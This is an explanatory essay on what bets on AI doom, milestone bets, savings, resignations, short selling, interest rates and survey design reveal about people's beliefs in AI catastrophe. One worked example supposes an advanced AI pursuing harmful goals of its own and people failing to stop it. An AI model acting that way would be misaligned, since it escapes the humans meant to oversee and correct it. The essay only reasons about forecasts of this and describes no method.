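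### Paying the pessimist first

An ordinary bet on extinction doesn't work because nobody would be left to pay or collect. In 2012 the economist Garett Jones described an alternative on Econlib, which he called an "uninsurance policy". The optimist pays the pessimist now, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum later if the world still exists. Jones suggested that a pessimist who expects disaster within twelve years and puts up collateral could take $1 now and promise $2 later. Without collateral, the pessimist might have to promise $4.

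In January 2017 Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030 unless AI outside human control has ended the world by then. Caplan wins if there are still "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". Formally he also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI they control.

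In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet on the same terms, this time with Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI. Caplan paid $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. He pointed out that he would double his money in less than four years, compared with 12 (strictly, almost 13) for the first bet. He also argued that believers in doom should be keener to bet than before, because AI has progressed faster since 2017 than most people expected.

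Colbourn had already made a much larger bet, which Grilo (2024) describes in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Vasco Grilo puts the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in ten million per year. Although he thinks animal welfare is the best use of donations, he gave €10,000 to PauseAI for the bet. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they will pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organization he chooses.

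| Bet | Paid at the start | Repayment if humanity survives | Due | Equivalent real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | January 2030 | 5.5% a year |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | January 2028 | 21% a year |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | January 2030 | Just over 20% a year |

In 2025 another donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch. In return, Colbourn promised $7,500, adjusted for inflation, in two instalments, each owed only if more than a billion people are alive when it falls due.

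### What acceptance reveals

Suppose a pessimist receives $1 now and owes $2 in *T* years if humanity survives. Let *p* be her probability of extinction before then, and let *i* be the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) that she uses to compare money later with money now. In today's money, the debt has an expected cost of 2(1 − *p*)/(1 + *i*)^*T*. She gains from the bet if this is less than $1, which happens when

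*p* > 1 − 0.5(1 + *i*)^*T*.

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the lowest probability of extinction at which the bet is worth taking. The table gives it for both of Caplan's bets, using *T* = 13 years for the first and about 3.7 years for the second.

| Real interest rate | Break-even, 2017 bet | Break-even, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
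| 10% | Zero | 29% |
| 20% | Zero | 2% |

If Yudkowsky discounted later money at 2% a year, accepting the bet made financial sense only if he put the chance of extinction by 2030 above 35%. At 5%, a chance above 6% was enough. At discount rates above about 5.5%, he would have profited even if he was sure that humanity would survive. The equivalent rate for the 2026 bet is a little over 20%, which only someone who borrows at very high interest would use.

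Accepting the bet shows only the minimum probability a person assigns to catastrophe. At 2% interest, someone who put that probability at 40% and someone who put it at 95% would both have taken the 2017 bet. Harsher terms would distinguish them. In return for $100 in 2017, a person certain of survival should have promised no more than $129 in 2030. A person who put the probability of catastrophe at 50% could have promised up to $259, and a person who put it at 95% up to $2,587. If Yudkowsky had promised $1,000, his acceptance would have implied a probability of at least 87%.

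A commenter on Caplan's post describes paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in a bet that requires Yudkowsky to pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives it. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky's side of the bet is worth taking only for someone who thinks there is less than a 1% chance that both will happen. Someone who thinks nobody will ever build such an AI could also take that side, but Yudkowsky plainly expects people to build it unless they are stopped, so the bet fits his claim that such an AI would almost certainly be fatal.

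Agreeing on terms can also make a pessimist's forecast more precise. Grilo quotes Colbourn as saying that AGI was zero to five years away and would have about a 90% chance of causing doom. If AGI was equally likely at any time in those five years, and doom followed at once, the chance of doom by January 2028 would be about 66%. When others questioned the bet, Colbourn put the chance that he wouldn't have to repay at 50%. Both estimates are extreme, but the one for the bet had a specific date and a definition of doom, which his first statement lacked.

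### Why not just borrow?

iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* points out that a bet in which the optimist pays first has the same cash flows as a loan with all the interest due at the end. Taking $100 now and repaying $200 in ten years is borrowing at 7.18% a year. Banks can't collect from the dead either, so anyone who has a loan profits if the world ends before it falls due.

This makes the break-even figures less informative than they look. Suppose a bank will lend Ruth $100 for 13 years at a real rate of 4%. She would owe the bank $167 if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't. Under Caplan's 2017 terms, she would owe $200 if humanity survives and also nothing if it doesn't. The loan is better whether she thinks the chance of doom is 1% or 99%. Her belief affects whether the bet is better than doing nothing, but not whether it is better than a cheaper loan.

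Yudkowsky met this problem years before he bet with Caplan. He had proposed that believers in a late apocalypse pay gold to believers in an early one, who would pay back twice as much once their date had passed. The economist Robin Hanson objected that prices in this market would only reproduce interest rates, which combine people's preference for having things sooner with their doubts about repayment. Yudkowsky conceded the point, and commenters on *Betting on bad futures*, a discussion of Jones's version, recalled Hanson's objection as decisive.

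Caplan replies that if the bet is only a loan, believers in doom should be taking out loans, and he writes that he has never met one who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy the last years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply similar reasoning to financial markets. They argue that real interest rates would be high if investors expected unaligned AI to kill everyone soon, and that current rates therefore imply investors reject timelines of under ten years. Anyone who thinks the markets are wrong can borrow cheaply now.

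Some pessimists have trouble getting ordinary loans. Colbourn has assets but no stable income, and says he failed to get a mortgage for that reason. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate could rise or a crash could force him to sell. One critic of his bet with Grilo said he should have borrowed the €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid roughly €15,000 four years later. At 10% a year, the debt in January 2028 would be about €14,200, at least €5,800 less than he has promised Grilo. Part of that difference pays for a loan without collateral, but he must be getting something other than money for the rest.

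### Spending the winnings before the end

*How can I bet on short timelines*, written by someone who gave a 50% chance that "the point of no return" would come by 2030, objects that money is only valuable before that point. This rules out any bet that pays the pessimist afterwards. The objection is weaker against Caplan's kind of bet, which pays the pessimist at the start, but he still has to find a use for the money in the time left. Someone with a comfortable income might enjoy an extra €50,000 over the next five years, but owing €100,000 if the world survives could ruin him. He may reasonably decline the bet and plan for the future in which he is alive to need his savings, even if he thinks that future is the less likely one.

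Grilo's bet avoids this problem because the money went to a cause. Colbourn thinks €10,000 spent on PauseAI in 2024 does far more good than twice as much in 2028. Someone who believes in the danger and thinks campaigning can reduce it has more use for early money than someone who would spend it on a holiday. But Colbourn's willingness to bet then also depends on his faith in PauseAI. Someone with the same probability of doom who thought campaigning was useless would have less reason to accept.

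Another suggestion is for the pessimist to bet on something that makes survival more likely, such as a government moratorium on new data centres. She would then win money in the futures where she expects to live to spend it. Critics replied that money might not matter much after a really good policy, and that the bet gives the other bettor a reason to work against the moratorium. The bet would also measure her view of politics more directly than her view of AI.

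### Getting repaid

Bob, the optimist, also has a reason to refuse the bet. If Alice believes the world will end on a certain date, she will have spent her money by then, so Bob will not lend to her, and the more sincere she seems, the less he can expect to be repaid. A commenter on *Betting on bad futures* adds that believing in doom next year is itself evidence that a person is a bad credit risk.

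Setting the repayment aside in advance would reassure the optimist but remove the benefit to the pessimist. Colbourn received €10,000. To be sure of having €20,000 to repay in January 2028, he would have had to lock up about €16,700 in 2024, assuming a 5% real return. That would have left him with about €6,700 less to spend before any catastrophe than if he had never bet. Yudkowsky raised this objection to Colbourn's bets, and commenters on Grilo's post agreed with him.

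The pessimist can pledge something she goes on using. If she mortgages her house, she can live in it until the catastrophe and spend the loan as well. Colbourn offered a house as security, but was told that such a contract probably couldn't be enforced. Another commenter warned that a private loan secured on a house might break the rules on mortgages and on excessive interest. The pessimist can also promise to repay from future earnings, which lets her spend everything beforehand, but the optimist can't seize those earnings in advance.

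The remaining question is whether an optimist can trust a pessimist to repay. Grilo calculated that he needed to receive only 60% of the promised money to beat investing in shares, and he expected to realize about 90% of the possible benefit. Another participant argued that someone who thinks the world is almost certainly doomed has little reason to protect his reputation, and might do more good by spending the repayment money on preventing doom. Colbourn rejected this, saying that burning the commons for short-term gain is how people got into the danger in the first place. His answer is reassuring about his character, but an optimist still has to trust that he means it.

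### Small stakes and publicity

A commenter on Caplan's post mocked the idea of proving one's sincerity about the fate of the world with a hundred dollars, but Yudkowsky did not claim that the bet proved his. He said that in 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency, while Caplan had won all of his bets. He therefore asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival to exploit Caplan's luck. He warned that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but added that readers might infer something from his thinking that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for. The best-known bet on AI doom is thus partly a joke, and its terms are weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than his published arguments are.

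Colbourn, by contrast, openly used his bets as advocacy. He called the signalling value "pretty important", and said it would be a win if the attention persuaded even one more person to take near-term doom as seriously as he did. He thought a small sum would have less impact, and he would have preferred to bet against someone who wants AI to go faster, rather than Grilo, a fellow effective altruist.

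Publicity can make a bet weaker evidence of what the bettor believes. At a real interest rate of 5%, someone who sees no danger from AI would lose about $167 in today's money by accepting the 2026 terms. A campaigner who valued a mention by a famous economist at more than that could accept without believing the prediction. Doing the same with Grilo's terms would cost about €6,700, which makes posturing less attractive but still plausible, since campaign groups often spend that much on publicity. One commenter thought it slightly harmful to present a bet as a statement of belief when the bettor mainly hopes to profit from attention to his cause. Colbourn replied that he didn't expect to lose money, because he gave himself a 50% chance of not having to repay and expected his investments to more than double if humanity survived.

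That second reason creates another problem, because someone who expects his investments to double can profit from borrowing at these rates even if everyone survives. Colbourn's acceptance therefore reflects his optimism about start-ups and cryptocurrency as well as his pessimism about AI. Better evidence of his sincerity than the financial terms is that he looked for large bets for a long time, offered to go up to $250,000 and explained his reasoning to people who attacked it.

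### What a refusal shows

Caplan's terms are a bad deal for most people who worry about AI. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Assuming exactly 10%, spread evenly over the ten years, he would put the chance by January 2030 at about 4%. At 5% interest, he would need to put it at 40% to break even on Caplan's terms. In return for $250 now, he could sensibly promise up to about $311 in 2030, while someone who saw no risk could promise $299. No optimist would go to the trouble of arranging a bet over a $12 difference, and the risk of non-payment would outweigh it anyway.

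Some quoted probabilities of doom, such as those from AI Impacts and the February 2026 summit, also cover permanent disempowerment. Someone who expected AI to disempower humanity without wiping it out would lose Caplan's bet even if she was right.

Refusing a bet on AI catastrophe is evidence about a person's sincerity only when they have stated a very high probability of extinction by a near date and the terms are much better than that probability requires. Suppose a speaker says there is a 90% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2030, and an optimist offers him $250 now, without collateral, in exchange for $500 in 2030 if humanity survives. If he believes his forecast, his expected repayment is worth about $42 today at 5% interest. If he refuses, he should be able to explain why. Not wanting to encourage such bets is a possible reason, but not a strong one.

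One refusal to bet is weak evidence of insincerity. Suppose 95 of every 100 sincere believers would turn down a bet on AI catastrophe because they find it distasteful, tedious or legally awkward, and 99 of every 100 posturers would turn it down too. These numbers are invented, but not absurd for such an unusual arrangement. A refusal would then raise the odds of posturing by a factor of only 1.04, while an acceptance would raise the odds of sincerity by a factor of five, or less if publicity attracted posturers.

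Slow Boring complains that AI optimists label everyone with safety concerns a "doomer" and then wonder why these people don't act as though the world is doomed. Many of those people never gave a probability that would justify dramatic behaviour. Another reply compares people worried about AI to those who feared nuclear war in the twentieth century but didn't rearrange their finances around it. Hardly anybody considers the latter hypocrites, though few of them claimed that war was more likely than not within four years.

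Caplan also treats how rarely anyone asks him to bet as evidence. He wrote in 2026 that nobody except Yudkowsky had tried to make the bet with him before Colbourn. But Colbourn had written two years earlier that he had tried to interest Caplan in a bet, "to no avail". Caplan may never have seen the offer, or may have disliked its terms. A shortage of bets therefore doesn't necessarily mean that nobody is offering them.

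### The optimists

Optimists rarely face the same test, although Colbourn's experience suggests that they are slow to bet too. For nearly a year before his agreement with Grilo, he had a public offer on X to take money now and repay double in five years. It attracted one taker, for about $30. Once the Grilo bet became known, several people offered to bet against him, some for as much as six figures, but some of them were also worried about AI and only thought his dates were too early. Doubt about repayment is a good reason for optimists to decline, and they should accept that pessimists can have good reasons too.

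An optimist who accepts such a bet shows very little about his view of AI. Caplan described the 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his $100 without Yudkowsky. Government bonds would also have been useless to him after the end of the world, so the bet was attractive compared with saving at any probability of doom, provided he expected Yudkowsky to pay. Even someone who privately thought extinction was almost certain would have done well to make the same offer with $100 he wasn't going to spend.

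To show that he believes the risk of catastrophe is under 1%, an optimist would have to lend to the pessimist at barely more than the bond rate. At a real rate of 2%, that means asking for about $131 in 2030 for $100 in 2017. But even with no AI risk, a 5% chance of non-payment would raise the fair price to $136, so asking for more than $131 does not necessarily show fear of AI. Bets on earlier AI milestones are a better test for both sides, because both would still be alive to pay.

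## Milestone bets, savings and careers as evidence of belief

Bets on what AI will be able to do by a given date avoid most of the problems with bets on the end of the world. Three of these bets have well-documented terms. The break-even probability in the table is for the bettor who expects more from AI.

| Bet | Stakes | Deadline | Break-even probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky against Caplan | Karnofsky wins $5,000 or pays $1,000 | End of 2044 | 17% | Open |
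| Brundage against Marcus | Brundage's charity gets $2,000, or he gives $20,000 to Marcus's | End of 2027 | 91% | Open |
| Yudkowsky against Christiano | Credibility only | End of 2025 | None | Yudkowsky won |

### The terms and the results

As Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is unsure whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan thinks AI will take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. Karnofsky wins if, in any year up to 2044, inflation-adjusted world output is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Quadrupling in 20 years would take growth of about 7% a year. Caplan judges the result and has promised to count production that official statistics might miss, such as AI systems building things in outer space.

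Karnofsky should want this bet if he puts the chance of either outcome above 17%, assuming a dollar is equally useful to him whether he wins or loses. But if he wins because the economy has quadrupled, and his own income has quadrupled with it, an extra dollar may be worth only a quarter as much to him. That would raise his break-even probability for such a win to about 44%. People who expect AI to bring enormous wealth therefore have a good reason to turn down bets on it.

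In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. According to their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by then. The easier tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film. Three of the others are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery, so AI must do at least one of those three for Brundage to win. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide.

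By offering odds of 10 to 1, Brundage seems to be claiming at least 91% confidence that he will win. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. But both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the bet only decides who chooses the charity. If Brundage thinks Marcus's charity does 80% as much good as his own, losing in effect costs him $4,000 and winning gains him $400. With stakes that small, he might offer long odds partly to make a point about how fast AI is moving. Marcus's acceptance shows only that he puts Brundage's chance below 91%, and the two men rightly warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

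The third bet has been settled. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated the chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano converted the difference into "epistemic credit". A gold medal would be twice as likely if Yudkowsky was right, so it would double his credibility relative to Christiano's. Without one, Christiano's relative credibility would rise by a factor of only about 1.1 (92% divided by 84%). A commenter objected that doubling was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and Christiano largely agreed.

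In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), just enough for gold, and Christiano conceded the bet. Yudkowsky won although he had put the probability of gold at only 16%. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) attributes the result partly to luck, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

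Some bettors reduce the role of luck by combining several milestones. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes a bet whose milestones include olympiad gold, a robot that can reliably wash and put away dishes, and a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. The two sceptics would lose only if at least two of the listed milestones happened by the end of 2025.

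### From milestones to catastrophe

Each of these bets tests a belief about timelines directly, because the bet is on the forecast event or something close to it. A forecast of catastrophe depends on further steps. Suppose Ruth, the imaginary researcher, gives a 60% chance that AI will match human experts by 2035, a 50% chance that such an AI would pursue harmful goals of its own, and a 50% chance that people would then fail to stop it. Her probability of catastrophe from this route is 15%. A colleague who agreed with her 60% but gave the other two steps 10% each would accept the same milestone bets, though his probability of catastrophe would be 0.6%.

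Real people also agree about AI progress while disagreeing about its dangers. Prakash Narayanan, who expects AI to start improving itself within a year and puts the probability of doom at zero, would be on Yudkowsky's side of most bets about AI progress. The sceptics and worriers convened by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023 almost agreed that AI would surpass people in most fields by 2100. Christiano's list of what he would learn from an AI winning an olympiad gold doesn't include catastrophe either. He expected it to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt transition from 30% to 50%.

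The two men looked for a bet that would test their deeper disagreement. Yudkowsky thought it less likely than Christiano did that the world economy would double over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended. They found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time. The Caplan–Karnofsky bet might also not pay out in a catastrophe. It covers a disaster that halves the economy, but no money changes hands if either man dies before it is resolved.

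### Refusing to bet against one's own side

Money does not always make forecasters set allegiance aside, though people often assume it does. Morewedge, Tang and Larrick (2016), in *Betting Your Favorite to Win*, found that many people give up money rather than bet against their own side. They offered American voters and sports fans the chance to bet that their own candidate or team would lose. Such a bet works like insurance, since the money would soften the disappointment, but most people preferred to bet on their own side.

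In two of the studies, the researchers offered college sports fans a free bet that paid a real $5 if their team lost. Fans had nothing to lose by accepting, even if they were certain their team would win, but more than 45% said no, so their forecasts can't explain the refusals. Morewedge and colleagues conclude that people refuse because accepting would make them feel disloyal. The Journalist's Resource's *Most people won’t bet against favorite candidates, teams* reports that the researchers found no sign that superstition or fear of reprisals was responsible, and that comparing the bet to insurance didn't make fans more willing to accept. Offering more money did increase their willingness.

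The finding weakens some of the evidence from paid predictions. When Graham and Yair offered Republicans a choice of tickets in 2020, some of those who chose the Trump ticket may have expected Biden to be president but disliked the idea of profiting from it. In the AI debate, an employee who is proud of her company's models might refuse to bet that they will miss a milestone, even at good odds, and a campaigner might refuse a bet that pays if AI turns out to be safe. Marcus and Brundage each took the side they were already known for. A public bet with small stakes can therefore be another way to show support for a side.

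### Savings

Some people instead act on their beliefs in their own lives. The Atlantic reported in 2025 that a researcher who fears an AI catastrophe had stopped saving for retirement. If he is wrong, he will be poorer in old age, a larger loss than most people risk by stating a probability.

To stop saving altogether implies an extreme belief. A dollar saved for 30 years at a real return of 4% grows to about $3.24. Someone who values a dollar then as much as a dollar now should keep saving unless the chance that the money will be useless is above 69%. The threshold is higher for someone with no other income in old age, who would badly need the money if he survived. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would, if the risk stayed at 10% per decade, mean about a 27% chance of catastrophe in 30 years. A saved dollar would still be worth $2.36 on average, so he has good reason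 to pay into a pension. People who put the risk at 10% or 20% can therefore keep saving without contradicting themselves.

People may also stop saving because they expect AI to bring abundance. Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, reports Elon Musk's prediction that within a decade or two AI will create so much wealth that people won't need to save. Someone who expects either ruin or abundance, but doesn't know which, has the same reason to stop saving as someone who is sure of ruin. Many people who never think about AI also save too little, and expecting catastrophe can serve as an excuse for doing so. A campaigner may also benefit from telling a journalist that they don't save.

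### Leaving a job

People usually give up more by resigning from an AI company than by answering a survey or making a $100 bet. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic about two months before it sold shares to the public, and employees who leave early usually lose any shares they have not yet earned. Fortune (2026) also discusses the earlier resignation of a researcher named Sharma in February.

A resignation is mostly evidence of a person's moral views. If Ruth leaves her laboratory, her own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe barely changes. She might leave because she thinks there is a 60% chance of catastrophe, or because she thinks the chance is 3% and doesn't want even that on her conscience. Other people leave because of exhaustion, a quarrel with a manager or a better offer, and mention the risk because it also concerns them.

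Publicity is another possible motive. Fortune notes that Sharma's resignation came almost exactly when American opinion on data centers turned from an even three-way split to majority opposition, and by September 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disapproved of building them rapidly. The timing would have suited someone starting a career as a critic of AI, but a sincere person would also want an audience.

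Moving into AI safety work from another field is weaker evidence of belief, because the new job may pay well and be more enjoyable. The decision also depends on how much good people think they can do, so a person who put the risk at 90% but thought nothing could be done might stay in their old field.

### Building what one fears

Critics are more suspicious of people who say their work at AI companies might kill everyone but continue doing it, and doubt that they really believe this. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that the personal downside of taking such a risk can be small relative to the benefits, and smaller still under competition, because others may take the risk anyway.

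Suppose an engineer's work adds one in a million to the chance of extinction, and he values his own life at $10 million. The added risk to himself costs him $10, which is trivial next to his salary. If he values each of eight billion strangers at a thousandth as much as himself, the cost rises to about $80 million, and he should resign. But if an equally good engineer would replace him, resigning would barely change the risk, so the cost of staying is close to zero. An engineer who sincerely believes the risk is high may therefore stay because he cares little about strangers, or because he expects to be replaced.

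People also stay in AI research for reasons they consider good. Daniel Eth's *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?* (2023) lists the beliefs that one's own research isn't dangerous, that advanced AI would reduce other global risks by more than it adds, and that its benefits outweigh even a risk of extinction. The blogger Sean Goedecke argues that an AI powerful enough to end humanity is also powerful enough to save it, which gives people who think their own company is the most careful a reason to try to build it first.

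Even Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that anyone who builds superintelligence will kill everybody, don't treat building it as proof that developers don't believe in the danger. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for their book, says there may be a grain of truth in the cynical explanation that developers assume someone else will build it and "might as well get rich before they die".

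Accusations of hypocrisy are therefore weak evidence of what someone believes. An engineer who builds AI may think the risk is zero, or may think it is 30% and that his company lowers it to 28%. His response to evidence that his company is raising the risk would be more informative, but outsiders rarely see this.

### Shorting the market

Tyler Cowen has asked why people who expect catastrophe don't act on their belief in financial markets. The obvious way is to short shares, which means borrowing and selling them, then buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. Shorting would also push prices down and so warn everyone else.

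The main answer is that the profit arrives only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend it. Suppose Ruth puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 30% and expects investors to see it coming in a third of those cases. She shorts $1,000 of shares:

- In the 10% of futures where investors panic first and shares halve, she gains $500.
- In the 20% where the catastrophe comes without warning, she has no use for any gain.
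- In the 70% without a catastrophe, a 60% rise in shares costs her $600.

On average she loses $370. Shorting would be foolish although she sincerely believes a figure that most people find alarming.

Someone who expects AI to become dangerous usually expects it to become very useful first, and the companies that make it to become very valuable. If she shorts their shares, she has to put up more money as prices rise and may run out before she is proved right. Put options, which give her the right to sell shares at a fixed price, would limit her loss, but they expire, and she would have to keep buying new ones.

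Some believers say they acted on their views by buying shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI runs on. This is good evidence that they expected AI to grow, but someone optimistic about AI would have bought the same shares. Similarly, company leaders who spend billions on data centers evidently expect AI to be profitable, but it could be profitable without approaching human ability.

### Interest rates

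Interest rates seem to offer a better test, because they should rise whether people expect AI to bring disaster or great wealth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that people who expect to be dead or much richer soon have little reason to save. If enough people think so, lenders become scarce and borrowers have to pay higher interest. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.

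In the simplest version of the theory,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + *γ* × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction,

where *γ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time. With *γ* at 1, an economy that investors expected to grow by 30% a year instead of 2% would have rates 28 points higher. A 50% chance of extinction spread over ten years would add about 7 points. Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it.

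Rates have risen since. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year US real rate in March 2026 at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. He considered this well within historical norms and very different from what the rate would be if investors believed "what the people in San Francisco believe". By 23 November it was 3.19%, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026), and the ten-year rate was 2.78%, about a percentage point higher than a year before. The record for the ten-year rate is 4.41%, set in January 2000. *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026) reports that investors received 2.903% on ten-year inflation-protected bonds at an auction on 19 November, the most since July 2002.

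Fear of AI is not needed to explain the rise in bond yields. Mint's *The robust US economy powers through rate increases and rising bond yields* cites strong growth, a Federal Reserve rate increase, government debt and oil prices. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, points to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies, so AI may be raising rates simply because data centers are expensive. In September, days after Amodei called for a slowdown, GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening, just wait* told bond investors to worry about inflation before worrying about humans losing control of AI.

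But if all investors adopted Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk of extinction per decade, the formula would add only about one percentage point to rates, roughly as much as they rose in the past year. Interest rates can therefore be evidence against the idea that investors think catastrophe is very likely soon, but they can't distinguish a 10% risk from no risk. Halperin says that even growth of 5% a year would be hard to detect in them. Rates also reflect the beliefs of investors in general, so a few thousand worried researchers could be sincere, and borrow as much as banks would let them, without moving the price of American government debt.

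Economists also dispute whether the effect goes in the direction the theory predicts. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing, so it is risky to put a single growth rate in the formula. Blockworks describes two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca with opposite conclusions. In the first, people who expect AI to replace human labour race to invest in it, and rates go up. In the second, the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.

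*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner, although under the simple theory yields should have risen.

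Under that theory, the average release lowered investors' expectations of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd if investors worried less about extinction each time AI improved faster than expected. Other economists suggest that AI gains go to wealthy people who save a lot, or that faster growth makes American government debt safer. Either would lower yields without changing beliefs about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't settle which explanation is right, but they think investors take transformative AI seriously. Chow and colleagues inferred nearly the opposite from the level of rates.

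## Asking questions in ways that reduce expressive answers

Bets and bond yields reveal little about what any one AI researcher believes, so anyone who wants to know has to ask. The organizer of a new survey or panel can remove some of people's reasons for giving expressive answers and measure part of the expressive answering that remains, but can't make people honest.

### Ask about policy first

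The questionnaire should first ask respondents what they think governments and companies should do about AI. Someone who wants a pause can then say so directly, and has less reason to express that view by giving a high probability of catastrophe. These questions should name specific measures, such as a limit on training larger models or mandatory outside testing. "How worried are you?" is too similar to the probability question to work here.

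In the political experiments, asking another question first narrowed partisan gaps by only about two points on average, so this step is easy but weak. It might even widen the gaps by reminding people which side they are on. A pilot survey could test this by putting the policy questions last for a random half of respondents. Asking the policy questions first also lets researchers sort respondents into camps before anyone mentions payment, which the experiment described below requires.

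### Define the event and the policy

The organizer should ask separately for the probability, by a stated date, of human extinction, of the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and of a permanent loss of control without mass deaths. If a single question covers "extinction or something similar", people with the same beliefs can give very different numbers.

Each question should also state what it assumes about policy, which is difficult to do well. Forecasters can be asked for the probability of catastrophe if governments sign a treaty limiting AI, and again if they don't, but the difference between their answers may not reflect the effect they expect the treaty to have. Karger and colleagues use face masks to illustrate the problem. A forecaster may expect governments to require masks mainly when many people are dying, and so predict more deaths with a mask rule than without one, even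 if convinced that masks save lives.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose that a forecaster thinks a treaty would halve the risk in any circumstances, but that governments will probably sign one only if AI starts to look frightening:

| | AI looks safe (70% likely) | AI looks frightening (30% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments sign | 10% | 60% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a treaty | 2% | 40% |
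| Risk of catastrophe with a treaty | 1% | 20% |

His honest answers are about 15% if governments sign a treaty and 8% if they don't. A newspaper could report that, according to the survey, the treaty nearly doubles the danger.

Karger and colleagues recommend asking people to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and that nothing else changes. The forecaster would then say about 7% with the treaty and 13% without it. The organizer should also ask for a forecast with no assumption about policy. Here that is about 10%, because it includes the forecaster's guess about what governments will do. Nobody can check the answers about an imaginary immediate treaty, so those answers need one of the methods for unverifiable questions described below.

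### Decide who will see the names

Anonymity lets an AI company employee who believes the risk is 40%, or a campaigner who believes it is 2%, say so without being punished by colleagues, employers or reporters. But anonymous respondents can still enjoy supporting their side, and a group of them can still try to move the published median. In a small panel, colleagues may also be able to identify someone from their job and type of employer, so the organizer should not publish those details next to individual answers.

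The organizer still needs to match each person's answers with later outcomes, and could do so using a code known only to an outside firm. Payment can also reveal who took part. A survey of psychologists about research misconduct avoided this by paying charities on the respondents' behalf, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), which reviews more than 25 methods of rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them.

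Anonymity also prevents readers from comparing a person's private answer with what she says in public. The organizer could ask respondents which figure, if any, they have given publicly, and publish only the average difference between their public and private figures. That would be direct evidence of the gap, although people who exaggerate in public may repeat the exaggeration in the survey to be consistent.

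### Pay for forecasts that can be checked

The survey should include questions that will resolve within a year or two, such as whether AI will cause an incident with more than $1 billion of damage. Ideally, the answers would also change people's long-range forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* suggests measuring this by asking forecasters for the probability of catastrophe under each possible answer to the short-range question. A question is useful if the two average forecasts are far apart and forecasters mostly agree on each. In the paper's invented example, the average probability of AI catastrophe by 2070 is about 13% if AI does well on a hard programming test by 2030, and about 1% if it doesn't.

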